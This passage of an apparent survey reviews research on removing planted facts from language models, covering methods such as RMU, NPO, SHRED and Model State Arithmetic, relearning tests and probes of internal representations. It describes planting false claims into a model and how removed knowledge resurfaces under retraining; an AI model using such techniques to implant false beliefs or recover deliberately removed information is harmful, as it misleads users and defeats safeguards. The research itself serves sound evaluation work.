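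The most obvious objection is cost, since anyone who can afford to retrain without the unwanted data could use the retrained model instead. That makes the definition impractical for routinely checking a large commercial model. It is less of a problem for research, where the aim is to find out which methods work before someone applies them to models that are too expensive to retrain.

A strict pass is probably unachievable even there, because no experimenter can try every efficient test. A more practical standard would set the tests in advance, include phrasings the removal method never used, and require the treated models to differ from the references by no more than the references differ from one another.

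## Applying removal methods to planted facts

Once an exposed model and a reference are ready, an experimenter can apply removal methods to the planted facts, using a forget set that contains exactly the text the model learned them from. Even then, most methods leave much of the knowledge in place or damage similar facts that the model should have kept.

### Removing half of the Hubble texts

Wei and colleagues tested removal on their largest perturbed model, which has 8 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens. They used biographies and passages from little-known books that had each appeared 256 times in training. Half of these texts formed the forget set, and the model was supposed to keep the other half. Texts that had not been planted served as a comparison. Because both halves had the same source and exposure count, a method could succeed only by acting on individual texts,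 not by weakening the model's memory of biographies in general.

A perfect method would give the model the same score as the standard model on the forget set and leave its other scores unchanged. For the biographies, the score was how often the model picked the right detail from several options, given the preceding text. For the book passages, it was the average log-probability per token.

Wei and colleagues tried RMU, representation rerouting and SatImp, each with a range of settings. Representation rerouting trains the model until its internal vectors for the forget set no longer point in their old direction. SatImp trains the model to assign the planted text a lower probability, weighting some tokens more than others. No method reached the target, though SatImp came closest. All three moved the model's scores on the forget set towards those of the standard model, but they also damaged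 its memory of texts it should have kept.

The retain set in this test was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles that contains nothing like the planted biographies. Wei and colleagues therefore also ran the test with the texts to be kept as the retain set. The overall pattern didn't change, and RMU and representation rerouting did worse, even though the methods should have had a large advantage from being evaluated on the same texts.

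*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) suggests why removing one fact also damages similar ones. It compares the weight changes that different facts produce and finds that, by this measure, removing "The capital of France is Paris" also removes "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84 per cent as strongly, because most of the representations involved are not specific to France. Biographies that share a template probably overlap at least as much.

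In 2026, Hu and colleagues applied more methods to the Hubble models with 8 billion weights, including their own, SHRED. It works in three steps:

1. The model reads a forget-set text, and a program records the probability of each token.
2. The program selects the tokens with the lowest probabilities, by default half of them. These tend to be names, dates and other details.
3. The model trains to reproduce its own old predictions, except that the target gives the planted token a probability of zero at each selected position.

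The unselected tokens serve as a retain set. A stronger variant, for facts that might reappear in different wording, uses a target that also excludes the most likely alternatives to the planted token.

The table shows how closely each model continued the planted biographies after removal. The remaining gap is calculated as in the previous section. The exposed model scored 1.000 and the reference 0.119.

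| Method | Word overlap | Gap remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 99% |
| NPO | 0.964 | 96% |
| RMU | 0.850 | 83% |
| SimNPO | 0.835 | 81% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.394 | 31% |
| SHRED | 0.113 | −1% |

SHRED's score nearly matches the reference's. Gradient difference, NPO, RMU and SimNPO all trained on a retain set as well, and removed very little.

However, Hu and colleagues did not report what happened to the biographies that should have stayed. They measured damage with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which can't show whether a method spared those biographies. Every model in the table scored between 49.9 and 51.2 per cent. MMLU is also an odd choice for these models because Wei and colleagues had planted some of its questions in them.

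On TOFU, Hu and colleagues did measure the effect on neighbouring facts. For the fictitious authors the model was supposed to remember, SHRED lowered the average probability of correct answers from 0.99 to 0.74. The overall utility score still rose from 0.63 to 0.66, because the model got better at questions about real authors and the world. So SHRED probably damages some neighbouring biographies in Hubble too.

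One of its TOFU answers also looks less successful than Hu and colleagues suggest. The planted birth date of the author Rajeev Majumdar is 9 June 1951. After SHRED, the model answered 25 March 1951, which they class as invented, like the reference's answer of 12 August 1971. But the year is still correct, as it is in NPO's answer, 17 April 1951. This could be a coincidence, but a test that marks the whole date wrong would miss the correct year.

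### Overwriting true facts and bringing them back

In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) planted false claims about real people to test whether removing them restores the true answers. They collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people and changed some of them, for example by moving Nelson Mandela's birthplace to the United States. GPT-4 then wrote 3,000 passages, each containing five false facts about one person. In some versions, the passages also included one to five true facts about unrelated subjects.

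The researchers trained Llama-3 8B on these passages, with each false fact appearing about 60 times, and then applied removal methods. The methods used the false passages as the forget set and ordinary web text as the retain set. The methods did not use any documents written to supply the correct facts.

The original model answered 65.8 per cent of the questions correctly. Passages with only false facts lowered this to 61.5 per cent, and passages that also contained five unrelated facts lowered it to 44.5 per cent. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues were surprised that unrelated facts made the false ones more damaging, and point out that adding them made the passages longer and more varied. NPO raised accuracy from 44.5 to 63.9 per cent, while gradient ascent reduced it further, to 38.0 per cent.

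They then used the passages with four unrelated facts to examine the questions that the original model had answered correctly but the exposed model got wrong.

| Method | True answer returned | A different wrong answer | False answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| Gradient ascent | 21% | 66% | 12% |

NPO would score 94 per cent and gradient ascent 88 per cent on a test that checked only whether the false answer was gone. The difference between them becomes obvious only when the test also checks for the true answer. Gradient ascent also destroyed about a third of the correct answers that the model still gave after training on the false passages, compared with 4 per cent for NPO.

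The true answers must have come from the model's own weights, so they had survived dozens of contradictory statements. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to repair a model, but it also suggests that a false claim could survive removal in the same way, remaining in the weights while the model gives the true answer.

Facts returned more often when the original model knew that kind of fact well. Citizenship and languages usually came back, while causes of death and awards mostly didn't. Recovery failed after a cruder form of damage, in which the researchers replaced common names such as "John" in Wikipedia passages with the names of five famous people. Accuracy on those five fell from 67 to 31 per cent, and no method raised it above 33 per cent.

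### Subtracting what an earlier checkpoint learns

The methods so far start from the exposed model and look for a way back. In the later paper *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei and colleagues use a saved checkpoint to estimate what the facts did to the weights, and then subtract that estimate. They call the method Model State Arithmetic:

1. Take a checkpoint from before the planted facts appeared, with weights θ₀.
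2. Fine-tune it on the forget set, which gives weights θ₁. The difference θ₁ − θ₀ is the forget vector.
3. If a retain set is available, fine-tune the checkpoint on a sample of it as large as the forget set, which gives θ₂. The difference θ₂ − θ₀ is the retain vector.
4. Subtract a multiple of the forget vector from the exposed model's weights and add a multiple of the retain vector.

In a formula,

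θ_new = θ_exposed − α · (θ₁ − θ₀) + β · (θ₂ − θ₀)

where α and β set the size of each adjustment. Suppose one weight is 0.50 at the checkpoint and 0.53 after fine-tuning on the forget set. If it is 0.61 in the exposed model, then with α = 1 and no retain vector it becomes 0.58. The exposed model keeps whatever else moved that weight from 0.50.

The ordinary task vector method also subtracts a vector, but obtains it by training the exposed model further. Rezaei and colleagues think this gives a worse estimate because the exposed model already knows the facts, so the changes from further training mix with its existing knowledge. A model that already predicts the planted answers almost perfectly also has little left to learn from them.

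They planted facts about TOFU's fictional authors in OLMo-2-7B, then tried to remove the facts about a tenth of those authors. As in their Llama experiment, GPT-4o judged which candidate answer each reply most resembled.

| Model | Planted answer gone | Matches the reference's answer | Other authors' facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed model | 19% | 14% | 94% |
| Model State Arithmetic | 84% | 42% | 82% |
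| NPO | 71% | 30% | 76% |
| RMU | 92% | 8% | 94% |
| Ordinary task vector | 53% | 26% | 82% |
| SatImp | 28% | 17% | 90% |

Using the earlier checkpoint clearly improved on the ordinary task vector, without further loss of knowledge about the other authors. But Model State Arithmetic still lost some of the facts that should have stayed. SatImp, which came closest to the target on Hubble, removed hardly anything here. RMU did not damage the neighbours here, though it had in Hubble. The measures and models differ, but a ranking of methods on one set of planted facts evidently can't be relied on for another.

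Results are similar on MUSE-Books, a benchmark with 29 books, four of them marked for removal. Model State Arithmetic reduced the model's ability to complete the four books to the reference's level, and the model scored 0.65 for knowledge of the other books, against the reference's 0.67. NPO also stopped the model from completing the four books, but a membership test could still identify them as training data almost perfectly, with a score of 1.00 against the reference's 0.45. Model State Arithmetic scored 0.37 on this test, a little below the reference. Rezaei and colleagues treat lower scores on the test as better, so a version using an older checkpoint gets full marks for a score of 0.04, which is hard to justify when the reference scored 0.45.

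On the RESTOR questions, Model State Arithmetic raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 44.3 to 64.0 per cent, recovering about 96 per cent of the loss relative to a model not trained on the false passages, which scored 64.8 per cent. NPO reached only 48.5 per cent here, although it had restored almost all of the lost accuracy in the original RESTOR experiment.

The difference in training may matter more than the difference in models. In the original experiment, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues planted the false facts using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They also had the removal methods operate on the same kind of added weights, which they considered crucial. This setup helps a removal method a great deal because it limits where the false facts can be, so NPO's good result might not hold for facts learned through ordinary training of all the weights.

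Yang and Yeung tested nearly the same subtraction on nonsense facts, under the name of task vector. They trained the original model on the facts to be removed and subtracted a multiple of the change from the exposed model. This tended to remove facts in new phrasings as well as familiar ones. Gradient ascent, NPO and another method that changed the model through a loss mostly suppressed the phrasings used in removal, and 77 to 87 per cent of the resulting models still showed traces of the facts in other words. But the subtraction also damaged the facts that should have stayed, which agrees with the loss on the other TOFU authors. (Their version had no retain vector.)

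*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the subtraction separately for each weight. This improved both forgetting and utility on TOFU, but made little difference when a small model had to forget only two authors.

### How old the checkpoint can be

A developer may not have a checkpoint from just before the model trained on the unwanted data. Rezaei and colleagues therefore repeated their OLMo experiments with older checkpoints. The distances below are approximate.

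| Tokens between checkpoint and planted data | TOFU: other authors' facts kept | RESTOR: correct answers | MUSE-Books: knowledge of other books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 trillion | 64% | 45.7% | 0.51 |
| 1.8 trillion | 85% | 46.2% | 0.45 |
| 0.3 trillion | 85% | 47.3% | 0.63 |
| 0.1 trillion | 83% | 47.6% | 0.59 |
| None | 82% | 47.8% | 0.65 |

On RESTOR, the exposed model scored 37.6 per cent and the reference 49.8 per cent. Using even the oldest checkpoint recovered about two-thirds of this 12.2-point loss. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that false claims about famous people produce a very distinctive change in the weights. On the other two benchmarks, a checkpoint 0.3 trillion tokens old did about as well as the latest one, but with much older checkpoints the model lost more of what it should have kept.

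The planted data always came last in these experiments, so the results don't show whether removal works once a long stretch of ordinary training has followed the planting. A developer who discovers a private document in the middle of the pretraining data would need to remove its effect from a model whose weights have changed a lot since training on it. The Hubble timing models could be used to test this, because some of them received the planted texts only in the second or third quarter of training.

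### How the facts were taught

The wording of the training data can make the same fact easier or harder to remove. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned several models on fixed sets of invented facts and varied only the text that expressed them. One set came from TOFU, and the other had 862 facts about 100 fictitious people, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father."

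The researchers removed facts with gradient ascent or task vectors, and measured how quickly the model lost the target facts and the other facts as they increased the removal strength. They summarised each resulting curve as a score, where 0.5 means the model lost both at the same rate and higher values mean the method was more selective.

Training on three paraphrases of each target fact instead of one sentence made the targets harder to remove. Paraphrasing only the facts to be kept made removal easier, and so did paraphrasing everything. Wu and colleagues think that varied wording leads the model to store facts in a more organised way, which helps a removal method single them out. That may be right for the models trained on paraphrases of everything. But when only the targets were paraphrased, the training data had three texts about each target and one about each other fact, so repetition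 could explain just as well why the targets were harder to remove.

Putting several facts in the same passage had a larger effect. Wu and colleagues wrote paragraphs that each gave several facts about a person, such as Richard Perry's year of birth, home state, job and children, and then tried to remove only one or a few of them. In nearly every case the score was close to 0.5, so the methods destroyed the neighbouring facts about as fast as the targets. When each training text held a single fact, scores were generally around 0.6 or higher. Removal also worked better when it targeted all the facts in a paragraph rather than some of them, and when each fact had its own sentence.

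This makes the Hubble results look worse, because Wei and colleagues removed whole biographies in which nearly every detail has its own sentence, and both conditions make removal easier. Removing Dora Sloan's email address while keeping her occupation would probably be even harder. But Wu and colleagues only fine-tuned their models, so nobody yet knows how much a passage's layout affects the removal of facts learned in pretraining.

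Links between facts also seem to matter for real knowledge. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) studied facts about Harry Potter and United States senators. Models recalled more entangled facts more often before removal, but the relationship reversed afterward. A planted fact with few connections may therefore respond differently from a well-connected real one.

### How often the model saw the facts

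In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained four small GPT-2 models, with between 20 million and 210 million weights, from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies to isolate the effect of repetition. For a sixth of the people, the training data contained ten times as many biographies per person, in varied wording. The models also learned to answer questions, but only about a separate group of people.

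By the end of training, the models correctly answered about 80 per cent of new questions about both the frequently and the rarely repeated people. Krishnan and colleagues then trained the models to stop answering questions about one group or the other. The removal data contained only questions and answers, not biographies.

Gradient ascent pushed the smallest model's accuracy on questions about employers well below 20 per cent, both for people it had seen more often and for those it had seen less often. Exposure count made no difference on these questions, but the model was still about 20 percentage points better at completing biographies of the people it had seen more often. Larger models lost the ability to answer questions while keeping even more of the biographies. Teaching the model to reply "I don't know" was the most superficial treatment, since it still scored at least 98 per cent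 on completing biographies for both groups.

Krishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern with real facts in OLMo-7B, where rare facts were easier to remove than common ones. Because the model's pretraining data is public, they could count how often pairs such as a country and its capital appeared close together. They compared common pairs with pairs at least 100 times rarer. Even when the model stopped naming a common capital, its performance on a true-or-false test of the same fact stayed above 99 per cent. Common facts differ from rare ones in many other ways, so the experiment with invented biographies is better evidence that repetition itself makes facts harder to remove.

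*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) also links exposure to difficulty of removal, but its evidence is weaker. The ten papers that caused the most errors after removal averaged 27.6 test questions each, more than is typical in the dataset. A paper with more questions has more chances to produce an error, which could account for some of the link.

Exposure count is unlikely to fully explain how hard a fact is to remove. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) uses circuits, the parts of the model that work together to produce an answer, to predict how hard each example will be to remove. The same removal method gave different results on sets of examples predicted to be easy and hard.

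Two groups of facts may have the same accuracy before removal even though the model has learned one much more deeply. In a comparison of removal methods, a method tested on the other group would then look better than it is. Hubble could be used to measure this effect directly. In its 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies were enough for almost perfect accuracy when the model had the rest of a biography as context. An experimenter could run the same removal method on biographies with 16, 64 and 256 copies, which would all start from nearly the same score. Wei and colleagues report removal only for texts with 256 copies, so their results may be too pessimistic for a private detail that appears on a handful of web pages.

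## Testing whether removed facts can be recovered

A model that answers a question wrongly may still have the right answer in its weights. Suppose a model learned that Aidan Li, an invented person, was born in 1965. A removal method lowers the probability of 1965 from 90 to 20 per cent and raises the probability of 1958 to 30 per cent. The model now answers 1958, but it still gives 1965 a much higher probability than a model that had never seen the fact would. Alternatively, the method may leave the fact in the weights and train the model to avoid questions about birth dates. A recovery test trains the model a little further to see whether it can produce the facts again.

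A model can fail a recovery test even if its outputs match those of a reference model that was never exposed to the removed material. In an experiment from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers took models that had learned a skill, such as arithmetic, and trained them until their outputs closely matched those of a model that had never learned it. When they later trained all the models on that skill, the matched models learned it much faster than the never-exposed one.

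Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, who invented Aidan Li, define removal strictly. If the answer to a question had been different, the weights after removal should not differ in any predictable way. With Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the removal procedure, they require

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity is no help in predicting the other. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948, which might have been 1949. Nobody can rerun that piece of history, but an experimenter can plant 1961 instead of 1965 in a second model. Comparing billions of weights directly is impractical, though, so Deeb and Roger estimate what remains with a retraining test.

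### Removing two groups of facts and retraining on one

The test has four steps:

1. Collect facts that give no clues about one another, and divide them at random into a retraining group and a test group.
2. Apply the removal method to both groups.
3. Train the model again on the retraining group only.
4. Ask about the test group.

Retraining the model on Alla Nelles's birth year, 1936, gives it no information about Aidan Li's, but it may undo a general tendency to avoid or garble birthdays. If the model then gives Li's birth year correctly, the answer must have come from its weights.

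This works only if the facts are independent, which is hard to arrange with real knowledge. Deeb and Roger started with 3,260 biology and cyber-security questions from WMDP and kept only 785, because many others seemed to overlap. Dates of historical events are better, but knowing when a war began still narrows down when it ended. Randomly chosen birth years for invented people have no such links.

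Deeb and Roger used four datasets:

| Dataset | Facts | When the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events in the 20th century | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Academic and professional subjects, with different subjects in each group | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | The 785 remaining WMDP questions | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Birth years of invented people | Fine-tuning |

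They mainly tested Llama 3 8B, using 628 four-option questions for retraining and 157 for testing. For removal, they used ordinary sentences instead of questions. The removal methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on false statements made from the wrong options. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on knowledge the model should keep fell by no more than 5 per cent.

### What came back

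Deeb and Roger define the recovery rate as the treated model's accuracy on the test group after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. On the three datasets of pretraining knowledge, the rate was at least 88 per cent for every method. Stronger removal didn't help much. When Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the Years facts until accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25 per cent, retraining still brought back most of the dates.

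The results were different on Random Birthdays, where the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35 per cent for gradient difference and for training on false statements. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, but this result comes from only one dataset. A later section compares the two kinds of knowledge more fully.

An early version of the paper reported that retraining recovered the birthdays. Its dataset contained a few duplicate names with different birth years. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and retraining no longer recovered most of the information for those two methods. Because a few duplicates reversed the conclusion, it is worth checking planted facts for repeated names before training.

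A low recovery rate could also mean that the test missed knowledge that was still there. To check, Deeb and Roger built a model in which the knowledge was certain to survive. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98 per cent accuracy. Then they froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the other half. The retain set also consisted of invented birthdays, so this step had to suppress particular people's birthdays and not birthdays in general. The model's accuracy fell to 35 per cent on the removed birthdays and stayed at 82 per cent on the retained ones. Retraining raised accuracy on the removed birthdays to 83 per cent.

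So the test can detect quite selective hiding, at least of this artificial kind. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the test might still fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model. LACUNA also tests whether facts planted in chosen weights resurface.

Newer methods do much better on pretraining knowledge. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B. Before removal, the model answered 68.4 per cent of the Years questions correctly. RMU reduced this to 33.0 per cent, and retraining raised it to 64.3. A combination of three newer techniques reduced it to 25.9 per cent, and retraining raised it only to 30.9, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The model's general knowledge score barely changed.

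One of the three techniques steers removal away from the directions in which the model's internal vectors vary most across the forget set. Xiao and colleagues found that removal methods mostly alter these directions, and that retraining easily reverses the changes. Their result suggests that the 88 per cent figure reflects the methods of 2024 more than a limit on what removal can do.

### The same retraining on a never-exposed model

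Retraining can raise a model's score without recovering any removed facts, because it also teaches the question format and the typical range of answers. With planted facts, researchers can measure this effect by giving the same retraining to a reference model that never saw them. Deeb and Roger did this for Random Birthdays. The best score they could get was 49 questions out of 157 (31.2 per cent), compared with about 39 from guessing. Since that was the best result, some of the difference is probably luck.

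Their recovery rate doesn't subtract this baseline. A better measure, the recoverable share, applies the earlier formula for the remaining gap to scores from after the retraining:

recoverable share = (treated model − reference) / (exposed model − reference)

Here is an invented example:

| Model | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed model | 84% | 85% |
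| Model after removal | 33% | 70% |
| Never-exposed reference | 26% | 30% |

The recoverable share is (70 − 30) / (85 − 30), or about 73 per cent. The same calculation with the scores from before retraining gives 12 per cent, so a test without retraining would have missed most of the surviving knowledge. With 157 questions per score, the 73 per cent figure is uncertain by roughly 15 percentage points either way.

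In this example, the recovery rate without a baseline would be 70/85, or 82 per cent. That is close to the correct rate, but the error grows as removal improves. A method that erased everything would leave the model at 30 per cent, which would still give a recovery rate of 35 per cent.

This changes the Random Birthdays result more than the pretraining results. If the exposed model scored close to 100 per cent after retraining, a recovery rate of 35 per cent would mean a recoverable share of only about 6 per cent. The pretraining results have no never-exposed reference, but if the original model scored 70 per cent and guessing would score 25 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a recoverable share of about 81 per cent.

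The experimenter needs to retrain all three models identically and pick each one's best result in the same way. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, recorded accuracy after each of six passes, and kept the highest score on the test group. Picking the highest score inflates accuracy by chance, probably more for a model scoring near chance than for one near the maximum. Choosing the learning rate and number of passes on a third group of facts would avoid this.

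Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, use a similar control with the fictional authors from TOFU. They retrain a treated model on some of the removed authors and ask it about others. An answer counts as revived if its word overlap with the planted answer rises from below half of the exposed model's score to at least half. They then subtract the share of answers that a never-exposed model "revives" after the same retraining.

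### Timing how fast a fact returns

Another way to test recovery is to retrain the model on the removed fact and count the steps until the model can recall it again. Deeb and Roger object that such tests lack a reliable baseline, because nobody knows how many steps would show that the fact had only been hidden. Planted facts can provide that baseline.

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, tested recovery after ordinary forgetting, without trying to remove anything. Zhou taught a small model invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". Comparison copies either saw "Myrorak" and "zoridium" equally often but never together, or learned that the element was "queltrium". Zhou then trained all the copies on the same unrelated new facts for 100 steps, and finally on the pairing of "Myrorak" with "zoridium".

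The copies that had learned the pairing recovered it about 0.7 updates sooner than those that had seen the words separately. New facts took just under four updates, so earlier learning reduced the number of updates by about 18 per cent. Copies that had learned the wrong element had no advantage, which suggests that the faster recovery didn't come merely from practice with the question.

The copies that had learned the pairing needed slightly fewer retraining updates, but they also still gave the right answer a higher probability when retraining began. The advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for that difference. Still, an evaluator who sees a removed fact return in three updates should first check how many updates a never-planted fact needs, since it may need only four.

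### Whether the test teaches the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that recovery tests can add knowledge to a model, which researchers then mistake for knowledge that removal left behind. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors and used Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU and so had not been trained on those authors. Training it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions clearly improved its accuracy on the rest.

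Feng and colleagues attribute this to accidental patterns in the dataset that help a model generalise from some authors to others. Part of the gain may have a simpler explanation. The dataset has ten questions per author, so unless the split kept each author's questions together, the model could have learned about some of the authors it was later asked about.

Either way, the objection is serious for any test that reports only the treated model's score. Using a never-exposed reference largely answers it, because the reference picks up the same patterns from the same retraining and the formula subtracts their effect. Feng and colleagues recommend limiting and measuring how much information a test can add to a model. Random answers also help, because when birth years are random, retraining can add plenty of information without any of it concerning a particular person in the test group.

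Subtraction is less reliable when the patterns are strong. If the reference reached 75 per cent after retraining and the exposed model reached 85, the scale would be only 10 points wide, and sampling error could make completely removed facts look recovered. Such facts are unsuitable for the test, and retraining the reference first would identify them before anyone spent time on removal.

### Question format

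Feng and colleagues also applied NPO to multiple-choice biology questions and RMU to longer biology texts, then retrained each model on both formats. Recovery generally took fewer examples when the retraining format matched the removal format.

The results also depended on how answers were scored. Retraining restored accuracy to about its original level when the score was based on which letter, A to D, the model gave the highest probability. Accuracy did not recover in the same way, especially after NPO, when the score was based on the probability of the answer's wording. Feng and colleagues conclude that such results don't show whether the model still has the knowledge.

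A model can't reliably choose the right multiple-choice answer for a random birth year unless it has some information about that year. So if it recovers the fact in one format better than a reference model that was never exposed to it, that is good evidence that the information survived. Failure in another format shows only that the information is harder to extract that way.

An experimenter can write planted facts in every format and separately vary the formats used for removal, retraining and testing. A test is informative only if the exposed model can pass it.

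### Recovery from unrelated sentences

Removed facts can return even when the retraining data concerns other people or subjects. Researchers had mostly attributed the return of removed facts to retraining on related topics, for example when text about the character Harry Potter brought back passages from the novels. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, point out that in an earlier comparison the more closely related datasets were also larger, so the model trained on them for longer. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps, the related datasets largely lost their advantage in restoring facts. On questions about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text in Latin restored about as much as text about him.

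They then used TOFU to test the effects of topic and sentence structure separately. They removed facts about ten authors from a Llama-2 model and tested whether it could still name them, for example by asking for the name of the author born in Kuwait City on 8 September 1956. One retraining set contained other questions about the same ten authors. The other contained questions asking for the names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test questions.

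After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on questions about different authors brought back names of the removed authors after a few updates, but retraining on other facts about the removed authors brought back none. The latter result is surprising because that set contains "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait", which nearly states the answer. Yoon and colleagues also retrained a model with no earlier exposure to the removed authors on each set, and it never produced any of the names. The recovered names must therefore have been in the treated model's weights.

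Their explanation is that removal mainly suppresses the wording the answers share. Gradient ascent raised the loss on phrases like "The full name of the author is" more than on the names themselves. Retraining on similar sentences restores the phrase, and the model then produces the name.

This makes a failed recovery with differently worded retraining data weak evidence of removal. It doesn't invalidate Deeb and Roger's test, whose two groups deliberately share a sentence structure. With planted facts, an experimenter can write matched sets that change only the people or only the wording, and so find out which change affects recovery.

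Yoon and colleagues propose paraphrasing the forget set before removal, so that the method has less shared wording to suppress. After 50 steps of removal with paraphrased questions, retraining no longer brought back any names. The model also kept more of its knowledge of the other authors, with word overlap of 0.41 instead of 0.10. But the retraining set still used the original wording, which now resembled the removal data much less. Retraining on similarly varied phrasings might still bring the names back, so a fair test should include it.

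### Low recovery in a damaged model

A removal method can pass a recovery test by breaking the model. Zhou found that overwriting facts with wrong answers at a high learning rate made learned and never-learned facts almost indistinguishable, but it also ruined the model's ability to predict text, so Zhou excluded those runs. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) has a separate category, "globally destructive", for removal that affects the model's handling of general text nearly as much as its handling of the target subject.

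Planted facts that the method should have left intact provide a more specific check. If a model scores 30 per cent on both removed and retained birthdays after retraining, the method has probably damaged its memory for birthdays in general. The experimenter should also record how well the model learns the retraining group. If it can't learn those 628 birthdays even when trained on them directly, its failure to recall the other 157 isn't evidence that they are gone.

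## Comparing internal representations across checkpoints

A model can still hold information that every recovery test failed to bring out. Some researchers therefore examine the model's activations, the vectors it computes to represent each token at each layer. Each vector is a list of numbers, often a few thousand long. In the last step, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to score every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

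That last step can hide information, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2 and 1 for two tokens give the same probabilities as scores of 5 and 4, so a change in the vector that raises every score equally has no effect on the output. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove that a model's vectors can contain a lot of information about an answer even when its outputs contain none.

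The proof shows only that this can happen. To test whether it does, the researchers took models that had gone through removal and trained a new output matrix for each layer. They trained each matrix on the answers to 80 per cent of the forget set and tested it on the other 20 per cent. One question about a news article was when Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. A Llama-2 model treated with NPO answered 2004, but the new matrix at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

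Llama-2 probably learned in pretraining that the couple entered a civil partnership in December 2005, so a model that never trained on the article might have given the same year. The answer therefore may not be residual knowledge from the article. Reisizadeh and colleagues also found leakage for TOFU's fictional authors, which is better evidence because pretraining can't have taught those facts. But TOFU answers are partly guessable, and the new matrix for that model has about 260 million weights, so it could learn a lot from the 320 training questions. Without a reference model that never saw these facts, we can't tell how much of the leakage came from the treated model.

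### Probing for a planted attribute

A linear probe is a simpler tool, and planted facts make it easy to add the missing control. An experimenter might plant biographies of invented people and later want to know whether a model still represents their birthplaces.

1. Give the model a short text containing a person's name, and record the vector h at the last token of the name, at one chosen layer.
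2. Do the same for every person, then divide the people at random into a training group and a test group.
3. Train a classifier on the first group to predict the birthplace from the vector. It computes a score for each city from Wh + b and picks the highest. Only W and b change, and the model stays fixed.
4. Measure how often the classifier is right about the second group.
5. Repeat with other layers, and with a fresh classifier for each of the other models, including the never-exposed reference.

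The test has to use people who weren't in the classifier's training data. A linear classifier on vectors of 4,096 numbers can fit almost any set of labels for up to about 4,000 people, so it could score perfectly on its training data even if the language model had never been trained on the biographies.

The last step measures how well the probe can predict nationality from the name alone. Suppose it picks the right nationality for 90 per cent of people in the exposed model, 62 per cent after removal and 41 per cent in the reference model. The names account for the 41 per cent. The remaining gap is (62 − 41) / (90 − 41), so about 43 per cent of the planted information is still readable. Probing the pre-insertion checkpoint too shows whether later ordinary training taught the model anything more about names.

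Random attributes make probe results much easier to interpret. The dataset behind *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) gives each of 10,000 invented people a birthplace drawn at random from 200 made-up cities, such as Amyville, GA. A person's name gives no clue to their birthplace, so a probe on a model that was not trained on the planted text should be right about 0.5 per cent of the time. Accuracy clearly above that in another model must come from the planted text. The attributes should also be independent of one another, unlike those in *Physics of Language Models* (2023), where a person's employer determines the city of work.

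A probe also needs many people to share each value of the attribute. With 10,000 people and 200 cities, about 50 people were born in each city, which gives the probe plenty of examples. The same dataset has 67,200 possible birth dates, so about 86 per cent of people share theirs with no one else, and a probe trained on other people cannot learn it. Splitting the date into year, month and day solves this.

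Splitting a random identifier into single characters is less promising. The Hubble models could rarely complete an identifier from the name alone, so a probe at the name would probably find nothing even in the exposed model. A better test would be to give the model the rest of the biography and compare the log-probability of the planted identifier with those of a thousand random ones, in both the treated model and the reference.

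Two variations help to show what a removal method did. The experimenter can train the probe on people whose facts should stay and test it on those whose facts should be gone. If it works, the treated model still represents both groups in the same way. The experimenter can also apply the exposed model's probe to the treated model without retraining it. If the old probe fails and a new one succeeds, the method has moved the information and not deleted it. (None of these probes shows whether the model treats the fact as true, which needs a different kind of probe.)

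### What a never-exposed model can already do

The clearest demonstrations of this control come from models that sort images into classes. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) removed whole classes, such as airplanes, from these models. They then froze each model, trained a new final layer on the full dataset, and measured accuracy on the removed class.

| Model (CIFAR-10, one class removed) | Accuracy on the removed class | Accuracy with a probe |
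|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 94% |
| Random labels | 0% | 92% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 75% |
| NegGrad+ (a form of gradient ascent) | 0% | 67% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 77% |

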